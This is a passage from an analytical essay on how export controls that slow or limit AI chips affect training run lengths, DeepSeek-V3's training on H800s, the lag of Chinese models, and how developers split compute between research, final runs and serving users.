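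This is good evidence against the formula as an account of motives, and weaker evidence against it as a limit. A developer doesn't need to know about 1/g to lose to a competitor that started later with better tools. Buyers have also become much quicker to adopt new chips. In Epoch AI's sales data for the last quarter of 2025, about four fifths of spending went to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, neither of which had appeared in the data before the end of 2024. Only about 1% went to the older H100 and H200. (These figures cover sales, and developers may still train on older chips that they already own.)

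The formula assumes steady growth, but chips improve in jumps. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's new generation took over. If algorithms improve 3x a year and budget growth is left out, the limit would be 10.4 months at the slow rate and 6.7 months at the fast one. A developer that knew a new chip was about to arrive would therefore have good reason to wait for it. Still, the difference is moderate, because algorithms contribute more than chips to g in both periods.

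A bigger problem is that the formula counts the whole price of the chips against a single run, though a developer can use them for something else afterwards or rent them instead. Sevilla and colleagues say their model doesn't apply to a developer that rents a small share of the available capacity. Such a developer should wait until just before its deadline, then train very briefly on as many of the newest chips as the limits of parallel training allow. This shortens the useful run, so 1/g remains an upper limit. The strategy doesn't help a developer that can't get more chips.

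Useful runs could instead be much longer if developers restart from saved copies, as several commenters on *The longest training run* pointed out. Developers regularly save a model's state during training in case something breaks, and they can load it onto newer chips or continue with a better method. If a developer could adopt every improvement during training without expense or delay, starting early would have no disadvantage and there would be no limit on a run's useful length.

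Another commenter replied that upgrading a model during training has drawbacks, and gave the example of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. The team kept changing the system's design and settings while continuing to train the same model. They then trained a new model, Rerun, from scratch with the final code. Rerun won 98% of its games against the old model after 20% as much training. The comparison exaggerates how much upgrading wastes, since the team needed what they learned during the long run to write the final code. But it suggests that patching a model heavily can waste much of the compute used to train it.

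How easily a developer can use an improvement in an existing model depends on what has improved. Better data can be added quite easily. New chips may work best with a different model shape or numerical precision, and a model designed for the old chips will use them less efficiently. Some changes would make the old model useless as a starting point. The 2026 scenario assumes that developers add chips freely but never change their algorithms, so it underestimates the gains from software during a run and overestimates those from hardware. Its six-month estimate could easily be off by several months in either direction.

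### Doubling a day and doubling five months

Suppose a restriction halves the speed of a developer's chips and the developer responds by training for twice as long, still finishing on the same date. It performs the same number of operations as before, but has to start T years earlier and so loses T years of progress. The share of its original effective compute that it keeps is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 2T\,e^{-2gT}}{T\,e^{-gT}} = e^{-gT}$$

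The following table uses the two published limits, which correspond to g = 1.40 and g = 2.67.

| Original run | Run at half speed | Compute kept, if the limit is 8.6 months | Compute kept, if the limit is 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 days | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| 67 days | 134 days | 77% | 61% |
| 5 months | 10 months | 56% | 33% |

For comparison, a developer that keeps the original run length and accepts a smaller model gets 50% of the effective compute. Doubling a one-day run loses less than 1%. Doubling a run the length of Llama's is still worthwhile, but the loss is no longer negligible, and at 134 days the doubled run would almost reach the stricter limit of 4.5 months. A ten-month run exceeds both central estimates, though it is within the range of uncertainty around 8.6 months. Stretching a five-month run to ten months is hardly better than leaving it alone if 8.6 months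 is right, and considerably worse if 4.5 months is right.

A developer can still train a model whose run would exceed the limit. Suppose a developer with no deadline wants to do the same run, which takes five months at full speed. At half speed, the run would take ten months if it started today. With a limit of 4.5 months, the developer does better to wait 3.6 months for improvements and then train for 4.5, finishing after 8.1 months. The slow chips then delay it by about three months instead of five. Once the run would exceed the limit at both full and half speed, halving the speed always adds the time the combined inputs take to double, which is 3.1 months at Rahman's rates, or 5.9 months if only chips and algorithms count.

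This assumes that the developer benefits from progress while it waits, which export controls may prevent. If its chips neither improve nor increase in number, only better algorithms give it a reason to delay. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the longest useful run is then 10.9 months. It is 17 months at 2x a year and just under seven at 6x. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore usefully train for longer than its unrestricted rivals, because it gains less by waiting, but those rivals keep getting better chips in the meantime.

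### When progress slows everywhere

Since the limit is 1/g, anything that slows progress lengthens it. In an appendix, Rahman estimates the limit under a proposed treaty restricting AI development. The treaty is meant to stop progress in chips and algorithms entirely, but after corresponding with its drafters, he assumes that in practice it would only slow progress. Chips would improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, while investment would grow by 3%. The logarithms of these growth factors add up to 0.49, giving a limit of 740 days, or about two years.

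At these rates, a developer that doubled a five-month run to ten months would keep 81% of its effective compute, compared with 33% at today's rates in Rahman's calculation. A control that only slows computation would therefore hold it back less, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine slower chips with a worldwide slowdown. A country under export controls would not gain this advantage while the rest of the world keeps advancing, because other developers would have moved ahead by the time its long runs finished.

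Algorithms make up more than four fifths of the remaining progress in Rahman's scenario. If the treaty stopped research on chips and algorithms, leaving only 3% growth in investment, the formula would give a limit of 34 years. That is effectively no limit, so developers would choose run lengths based on other factors, such as hardware failures or the cost of power.

Progress could also slow without a treaty. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. It also expects each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of chips to take about a year longer to arrange. If budgets stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at their current pace, the limit on useful training time would rise from 4.4 months to eight. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations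 reach their limits* allows for runs of more than a year if developers expect slower progress or investment.

The effect may be stronger than this if progress in algorithms depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both bring larger gains in larger runs, so growing compute may explain much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms. The estimate extrapolates from smaller experiments, but if it is right, a general slowdown in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms. If every rate in the formula fell by half, a six-month limit would become a year.

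## What happened when China was sold slower chips?

Since late 2022, Nvidia has sold Chinese companies chips that it slowed to comply with US export controls. The early ones had slower links to other chips, and a later one, the H20, did arithmetic more slowly. These sales are the best evidence about the effects of limiting chip speed, but they aren't a clean experiment, because the rules kept changing and Chinese developers also got faster chips by other routes.

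| Chip | Arithmetic speed, relative to the H100 | Other differences | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | About 0.3 | Slower links than the A100, otherwise the same chip | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 1 | Links at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | Faster memory | Halted in April 2025, allowed again three months later |
| H200 | 1 | Faster and larger memory | Licensed case by case since January 2026; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |

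### Slower links

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a processing power threshold of 4,800 and an interconnect threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Processing power was measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the leading AI chip, reached both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could therefore take the chip outside the rule by lowering either figure slightly.

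According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the officials who wrote the rule expected that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They thought Nvidia would need years to design a new product that stayed under one of the thresholds. But Nvidia's chips contain fuses that the company can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links, left their processing speed unchanged and sold them as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, took only minor re-engineering.

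A V100 has about 40% of the A100's arithmetic speed and an eighth of the H100's. If the rule had worked as officials expected, it would have slowed training by a factor of 2.5 relative to the A100, and by a factor of about eight once American developers had H100s.

The actual slowdown was much smaller. In 2023 the Taipei Times reported that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks, and that it could double some costs. Naveen Rao, the head of MosaicML, which helps companies train models on limited hardware, also estimated a 10% to 30% slowdown and thought developers could use better algorithms to get around it for perhaps ten years.

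Nvidia had cut the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, a factor of 2.25. Runs lengthened by much less because chips spend most of their time computing. If a chip with full-speed links waits for data from other chips for a fraction c of the run, slowing those links multiplies the length of the run by

$$1 + c\left(\frac{900}{400}-1\right) = 1 + 1.25\,c$$

A run that takes 10% longer therefore implies that chips were waiting 8% of the time before the slowdown, and one that takes 30% longer implies 24%. With slowdowns of 10% to 30%, Meta's 67-day Llama run would have taken 74 to 87 days on H800s. The formula assumes that chips wait only for these links, which connect chips within a server, but data also travels between servers over a separate network that Nvidia didn't slow.

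An anonymous industry source gave the Taipei Times a harsher example, in which a chip that takes twice as long raises the cost of a training run from $10 million to $20 million. The source thought Chinese technology giants like Alibaba or Baidu could easily pay that. The figures were illustrative rather than measured on the H800, and they assume the developer can rent the extra chip-hours. The example was reasonable for training runs in 2023, when money was a smaller obstacle for Chinese companies than it would be for a billion-dollar run.

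Tencent, another of those companies, estimated that systems built with H800s would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. That estimate compares H800s with Tencent's earlier systems, not with H100s, so it shows how much a slowed chip can still improve on what a buyer already has. If Rao's estimate of the H100's speed advantage applies to Tencent's run, H100s would have finished it in about 3.1 to 3.6 days, so the restriction added less than a day.

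Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected the handicap to grow quickly, because the compute needed for training was doubling every six to 12 months. A chip industry executive said the rule was meant to avoid an immediate shock but weaken China's capability over time. A fixed threshold can do this if unrestricted chips keep improving. In the formula above, c increases when arithmetic gets faster and the links stay the same.

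The government changed the rule before anyone could test this. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the administration by December 2022, but the Commerce Department didn't ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year between the two rules, including some chips with little use in AI. CSIS cites reporting that large-scale smuggling had effectively no customers while the A800 and H800 were legal. The lack of demand for smuggled chips is good evidence that buyers considered the slowdown minor.

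### How DeepSeek trained V3

The best-known model trained on slowed chips is V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours, so the run took

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{2{,}048 \times 24} \approx 57\ \text{days}$$

By the 2023 estimates, the same number of H100s would have needed 44 to 52 days. Slow links therefore delayed V3 by 5 to 13 days.

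V3 was hard to train on such links because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. But the experts sit on different chips, which have to keep sending tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that exchanging data between servers took about as long as the computation itself.

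Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced the traffic. They also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which each chip computes on one part of the batch while the data for another part is in transit, which removes most of the waiting. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster and leaves less data to move. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800 for communication, so about 15% of each chip did no training arithmetic.

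The result can be checked against Meta's run. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Divided by the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for the main part of the run, this comes to about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Meta got 400 trillion from its H100s. DeepSeek's chips were thus about 15% less productive, although the 8-bit arithmetic should have made them faster. (The models differ so much in design that links can't explain the whole difference.)

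V3 was cheap mainly because it needed less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 405B. Its sparse design reduced the number of operations, and a developer with H100s could use that design too. The engineering for slow links kept the H800s busy but didn't reduce the number of operations.

DeepSeek would have had a motive to lie about its chips, since Nvidia could never legally sell H100s in China. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that many of DeepSeek's techniques make most sense for a developer with limited bandwidth between chips, so it very likely did use H800s. But V3's training run used 2,048 chips, probably only a small part of the company's computing power. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, reports that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s.

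### Slower arithmetic

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so Nvidia could no longer make a chip legal by slowing its links. The new thresholds covered total processing performance and performance density, which is processing performance relative to chip size. Nvidia responded with the H20. According to RAND, the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance, and DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s if the Commerce Department had set effective controls from the start.

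Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken up to 380 days instead of 57. Finishing in 57 days would have required about 13,700 H20s. Both numbers probably overstate the handicap, since slower chips spend less time waiting for data. If DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s, as SemiAnalysis estimates, it could still have finished in 57 days. But V3 would have occupied a large part of DeepSeek's chips instead of being a small job.

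Nvidia didn't have to slow the H20's memory, because the rule set no limit on it. Memory speed matters for serving a model, also called inference, because the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the weights they need from memory. Reading the weights often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic can serve a model well. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory is also about 20% faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35).

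In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had outstanding orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. Those chips were equivalent to about 190,000 H100s for training and nearly 1.6 million for serving models (inference). The control on arithmetic speed had therefore made each chip almost seven times slower than an H100 for training, but no slower for inference. IFP argued that the distinction between the two uses was already blurring, because developers now train models partly on text that other models generate, and generating that text is inference.

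Tencent apparently also used H20s for ordinary training. IFP concludes from the company's reports that Tencent may have trained Hunyuan-Large, a model roughly the size of V3, on them. A separate US rule forbids exporting such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which by IFP's calculation means a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s. Training Hunyuan-Large within that limit would have taken at least four months, and IFP thinks it likely that Tencent used a bigger cluster.

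That rule would have constrained developers much more than the chips' speed alone if the government had enforced it. With 2,700 H20s, a V3-sized run takes up to nine and a half months, which is longer than both of the previous section's central estimates of the longest useful run.

### Licensed chips that stayed in Hong Kong

Shortly after IFP published its analysis in 2025, the US government told Nvidia that exporting H20s broke the supercomputer rule, and exports stopped. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration reversed this three months later. Sales barely recovered. On Nvidia's third-quarter earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress reported only about $50 million in H20 sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). That is about 4,000 chips at the price implied by the orders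 IFP describes. By then, Beijing was reportedly steering state bodies away from Nvidia.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the chip as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. It has the H100's arithmetic speed and better memory, so although it is an older chip, it is hardly a slowed one for training. Some officials had come to think that selling it while holding back newer chips could slow China's push for chip independence and preserve the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

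The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that its conditions include testing in the US and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive for domestic use. Eligible chips also face a 25% tariff when they pass through the US. The US had thus moved from limiting chip speed to limiting how many fast chips China could buy.

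For months, almost no H200s reached China. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but the buyers held back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries even though more buyers had licences. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

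By November, the US had approved far more chips for China than China had let in. The US had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing unnamed sources, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

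A company with 10,000 H200s could do small training runs quickly. If each chip performed like DeepSeek's H800s, the company could repeat the V3 run in under 12 days. At the rate Meta got from its H100s, the cluster would need about 110 days for a run the size of Llama's and over nine months for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. The longer times come entirely from having fewer chips, since each H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100s Meta used.

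Prices show how much Chinese developers wanted more chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. At that price, the extra 16,384 chips in the Llama example would cost about $1.8 billion, compared with the $655 million assumed there. American developers can buy chips faster than the H200 without going through smugglers.

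On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier the US had released the rule setting the ceiling of about 750 H100s for data centres serving Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

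Chinese companies are now trying something close to Huang's advice to use more slow chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* relays a report that ByteDance and others have linked large numbers of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a desktop graphics chip that US rules allow. In early tests, these clusters could train small models. The chip's memory is limited in speed and capacity, so companies have asked server manufacturers to improve its performance.

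Reported orders range from more than 3 million chips for three companies, according to CNA, to more than 10 million across the industry. Nvidia plans to make 6 million over the next one to two years, and Beijing may not allow bulk purchases. If the orders go through, they will show how far having more chips can make up for slower ones. But success with small models would be little evidence of how the chips would perform in a frontier run, where many more of them have to exchange data.

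Trump has also suggested he might let China buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. According to JawaPos' *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026), he said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that this could happen in two or three years, once Nvidia has something newer. Such a policy would keep China a fixed number of chip generations behind, but the chips it could buy would get faster over time.

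### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models reach a given level of capability several months later than American ones, as we would expect if slower chips had a large effect. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models of December 2024 and January 2025 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which suggests a lag of about half a year. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

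Epoch AI's figure rests on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag is the time between the first American model to reach a score and the first Chinese model to match it. The measure includes only models that the public or testers can use, so it misses models that laboratories keep private. A developer can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is in ordinary use. A matching score doesn't mean a developer has enough chips to serve as many customers.

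Epoch AI also estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This lag measures how soon a capability becomes freely available, which matters more for misuse than for competition between the US and China. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the lag doesn't measure China's position because the comparison includes American open models and excludes closed Chinese ones.

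None of these figures isolates the effect of chips, because nobody knows how large the lag would have been if China could have bought H100s freely. American companies had a head start and more money, and would probably have led for some time anyway, so the seven-month lag may overstate what the controls have achieved so far.

Other factors have shortened the lag. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first rule, and only four other companies in China had as many. Smugglers have supplied newer chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also rent computing power legally in countries such as Singapore. The Indian Express reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading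 Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

Developers also learn from one another. They read published methods, and they can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves compute that the stronger model's developer had to use. This makes it easier to catch up than to lead. A developer with slow chips may stay seven months behind a rival for years, but fall much further behind if the rival stops publishing its methods or restricts access to its models.

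The lag therefore reflects leaky controls and can't show what well-enforced ones would do. The evidence on the H800 is much better, because the 10% to 30% estimate, the lack of demand for smuggled chips and DeepSeek's 57 days all suggest a small effect. There is no comparable evidence for a developer that had only H20s, because the companies that mattered most already had large stocks of better chips when the US banned the H800.

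### Did scarcity make Chinese developers better?

Some critics think the controls helped China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that engineers with limited computing power have more reason to use it well, and that DeepSeek's methods are the result. When China eventually makes its own leading chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient algorithms. On this view, a slowdown factor is partly self-defeating, because the restricted developer learns to train the same model with fewer operations.

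DeepSeek's work on moving data between chips supports part of this argument, because the company probably would not have put so much effort into it if it had owned H100s, which have faster links. But the work mostly avoided delays that the slower links would have caused. The critics' argument depends on the stronger claim that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient than it would otherwise have become.

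RAND replies that efficiency improves everywhere. It says better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months over the past 12 years. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so on that trend a developer could have matched GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. If GPT-4 took around 10²⁵ FLOP, V3 used about a third of that. But V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, and the estimate of GPT-4's compute could easily be off by a factor of two, so V3 looks roughly on trend. CSIS agrees that the size of the improvement was unsurprising, and says the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory achieved it.

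Comparing V3 with Llama 405B gives more support to the critics. Meta, which had plenty of chips, released Llama only five months before V3 and used more than ten times as much compute. However, much of the difference comes from Meta's deliberate choice of a conventional design that uses every weight on every token. One pair of models isn't enough to show whether having plenty of chips makes engineers careless.

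RAND also points out that the leading AI companies have spent heavily on computing, whereas start-ups with few chips would lead the field if scarcity produced better research. Scarcity may push a developer towards efficient methods, but it also limits how many ideas they can try and how far they can scale up the ones that work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money. He has an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but the tripled price of H200 servers suggests that other Chinese buyers face the same shortage.

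The other claim is that export controls drove China to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies stepped up work on domestic chips after 2022. In February 2025, Ren Zhengfei, a founder of the chipmaker Huawei, told Xi that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency. CSIS takes this seriously, and thinks export controls can at best slow Huawei and its manufacturing partner, SMIC. It expects that it will be very difficult to keep them from offering a real alternative to Nvidia.

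After the US relaxed its restrictions, the Chinese government kept most H200s out, and in July officials reportedly told companies to give Chinese processors priority for inference. For most of 2026, China's import policy slowed its developers more than US licensing did. This makes it harder to argue that American restrictions were the main reason for buying domestic chips, since demand for those chips should have eased when the restrictions did. The controls may already have convinced the Chinese government that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, in which case relaxing them came too late to undo the effect. Even so, selling China faster American chips is an unreliable way to keep it dependent on them.

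Chinese chips have improved, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how well they train large models. Alibaba told investors in November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek is reportedly working with Huawei to train its next model. In 2025 IFP estimated that Huawei's 910C had about 60% of the H100's performance for inference. At that rate, five 910Cs would match three H100s, which makes the 910C an easier substitute for the H100 than the H20 is.

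The harder problem is making enough of them. IFP estimated in 2025 that Huawei had components for only about a million 910Cs. These included more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which Huawei had bought through shell companies. The US has since tightened the rules for foundries such as TSMC. Huawei had also stockpiled more than a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies could not yet make at scale. At the end of 2026 Chinese chipmakers were still struggling to get advanced manufacturing equipment, and their AI chips remained in short supply.

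## Does slower hardware slow the whole research programme?

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 57 days and probably used only a small part of the company's chips. How much a lasting slowdown sets a developer back depends on how much other work its chips have to do.

### Where the computing goes

Final runs use a small share of the chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on computing for research and development (R&D) with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. (Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.) The rest paid for experiments at various scales, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which one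 model generates to train another.

These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share drops to about 12%. Epoch AI explains that the OpenAI figure relies on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. But the final run would still be a minority of R&D spending even if these estimates were off by a factor of two.

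| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving users | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |

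Anthropic's 2025 figures are Epoch AI's interpretation of news reports. The 2026 figures come from the company's stock market prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The R&D figure in the prospectus includes Anthropic's own use of its model, Claude, and up to $640 million more went on free public access. OpenAI has moved the other way, and in 2025 it divided its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

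Reinforcement learning (RL) is the hardest use of compute to measure. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all of its gains over 18 months came from RL and other training after the main run. Epoch AI could only assume that RL for the o-series took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading developer will use 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for synthetic data.

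During reinforcement learning (RL), a model spends much of its time generating text, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for ordinary training. A chip like the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory, would therefore lose less speed in RL than in the main training run. A control that halves arithmetic speed slows some work by less than a factor of two, whereas halving the number of chips comes much closer to halving the speed of everything.

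### Half as many experiments

Suppose a developer sets aside 50,000 H100s for experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each, about a fortieth of the Llama run. If each chip delivers 400 trillion FLOP/s, as Meta's did, the developer completes about 52 experiments a month. If the chips run at half speed, it completes 26. It can run as many experiments at once as before and wait twice as long for each, or give each one twice the chips and run half as many at once. If each round of experiments depends on the results of the last, the second option is better because results arrive as quickly as before, but the developer tests fewer ideas in each round.

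The delay to the final training run can be much smaller than the delay to the whole project. Suppose one cluster of 16,384 chips had to do all of a project's R&D computing, and the Llama run was a tenth of it. (Meta had far more chips.) The run would take 67 days and everything else would take 603. Halving the chips' speed would add 67 days to the run and 603 days to the rest.

This probably overstates the loss somewhat. Denain and Wu note that research chips often sit idle between runs or while engineers fix a failed job, and slower chips don't lengthen those pauses. If pauses account for 30% of the time at full speed, halving chip speed makes the work take 1.7 times as long, so the developer completes 59% as many experiments in the same period.

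Serving users can make the loss to research much worse. OpenAI used about half its computing to serve users in 2025, so if its throughput had halved and it had kept serving everyone as before, it would have had nothing left for R&D. Under the same conditions, Anthropic's throughput for everything besides paying customers in the first half of 2026 would have fallen from 73% of its original total to 23%. In practice, either company would have raised prices or limited usage to spread the loss between customers and research.

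A developer that is catching up can learn from others and may be able to skip some experiments, which might explain why MiniMax put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs than OpenAI did. A developer that raised this share from 9.6% to 22.6% would have 2.4 times as much compute for final runs, more than enough to offset a twofold slowdown. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

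### Converting a slowdown into a lag

How many months behind does a lasting slowdown put a developer? Suppose frontier training compute grows by a factor G every year, and a restricted developer always has 1/f of the frontier's compute. The developer reaches any given level of compute when the frontier has grown by another factor of f, so

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln f}{\ln G}$$

At growth of 5x a year, a slowdown factor of two gives a lag of ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The lags in the table below are calculated from this formula, not measured.

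| Slowdown factor | Lag in compute at 5x a year (range for 4x–6x) | Lag in compute at 2.5x a year | Lag in effective compute at 5x, with shared algorithms improving 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 months (1.8–2.3) | 3 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 5 months (4.6–6.0) | 9 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 17 months (15–20) | 30 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 34 months (31–40) | 60 months | 20 months |

When throughput grows fivefold a year, a developer working at half speed stays five months behind one at full speed, because each has done most of its computing recently. Even a hundredfold slowdown causes a lag of less than three years. In the earlier example, where both developers had constant throughput, the slower one fell another six months behind every year.

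In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the compute used for final training runs had grown by an average of 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The total compute available to individual developers seems to have grown almost as fast. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

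Developers can't keep growing this fast indefinitely if the computing power of newly sold chips grows by only 2.5x a year. They have been outgrowing the supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they had half and grew 4x a year while the total grew 2.5x, they would be using all of it within 18 months. Their growth therefore has to slow, which lengthens every lag in the table. At 2.5x a year, they would need nine months to make up a factor of two.

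The formula assumes that the restricted developer's compute grows as fast as everyone else's after the initial loss, and that it gives the same share to final runs. The lag also depends on who gets better algorithms. If both developers always have the same algorithms, and these improve 3x a year, the restricted developer makes up part of its loss by waiting for them. Losing a factor of two in compute then puts it three months behind in effective compute instead of five. Epoch AI's review of software progress gives a best guess of 10x a year (80% range 2x to 50x), which would reduce the lag to two months.

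Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. By the same arithmetic, that corresponds to having 2.6 times less compute, or 4.9 times less if both sides share algorithms that improve 3x a year. Patel's estimate of a tenfold difference in chip supply would give a lag of 10 to 17 months. The observed lag is shorter, as one would expect given how leaky the controls have been. (How much lag is useful is a separate question.)

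### When compute grows more slowly

A developer whose compute grows more slowly than a competitor's falls further behind each year. Suppose two developers start with equal compute, and one increases it 5x a year while the other manages 2.5x because a restriction limits how many new chips it can add. The first has twice as much compute as the second after one year and eight times as much after three. The second reaches the first's one-year level nine months late, its two-year level 18 months late, and its three-year level 27 months late.

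The formula uses the follower's growth rate because the follower has to close the gap. Slower growth therefore causes a longer lag than the compute ratio between the two developers suggests. In this example, the lag reaches 17 months after about 1.9 years, when the ratio is less than four. A developer that suddenly lost nine tenths of its compute but kept growing at 5x a year would also lag by 17 months.

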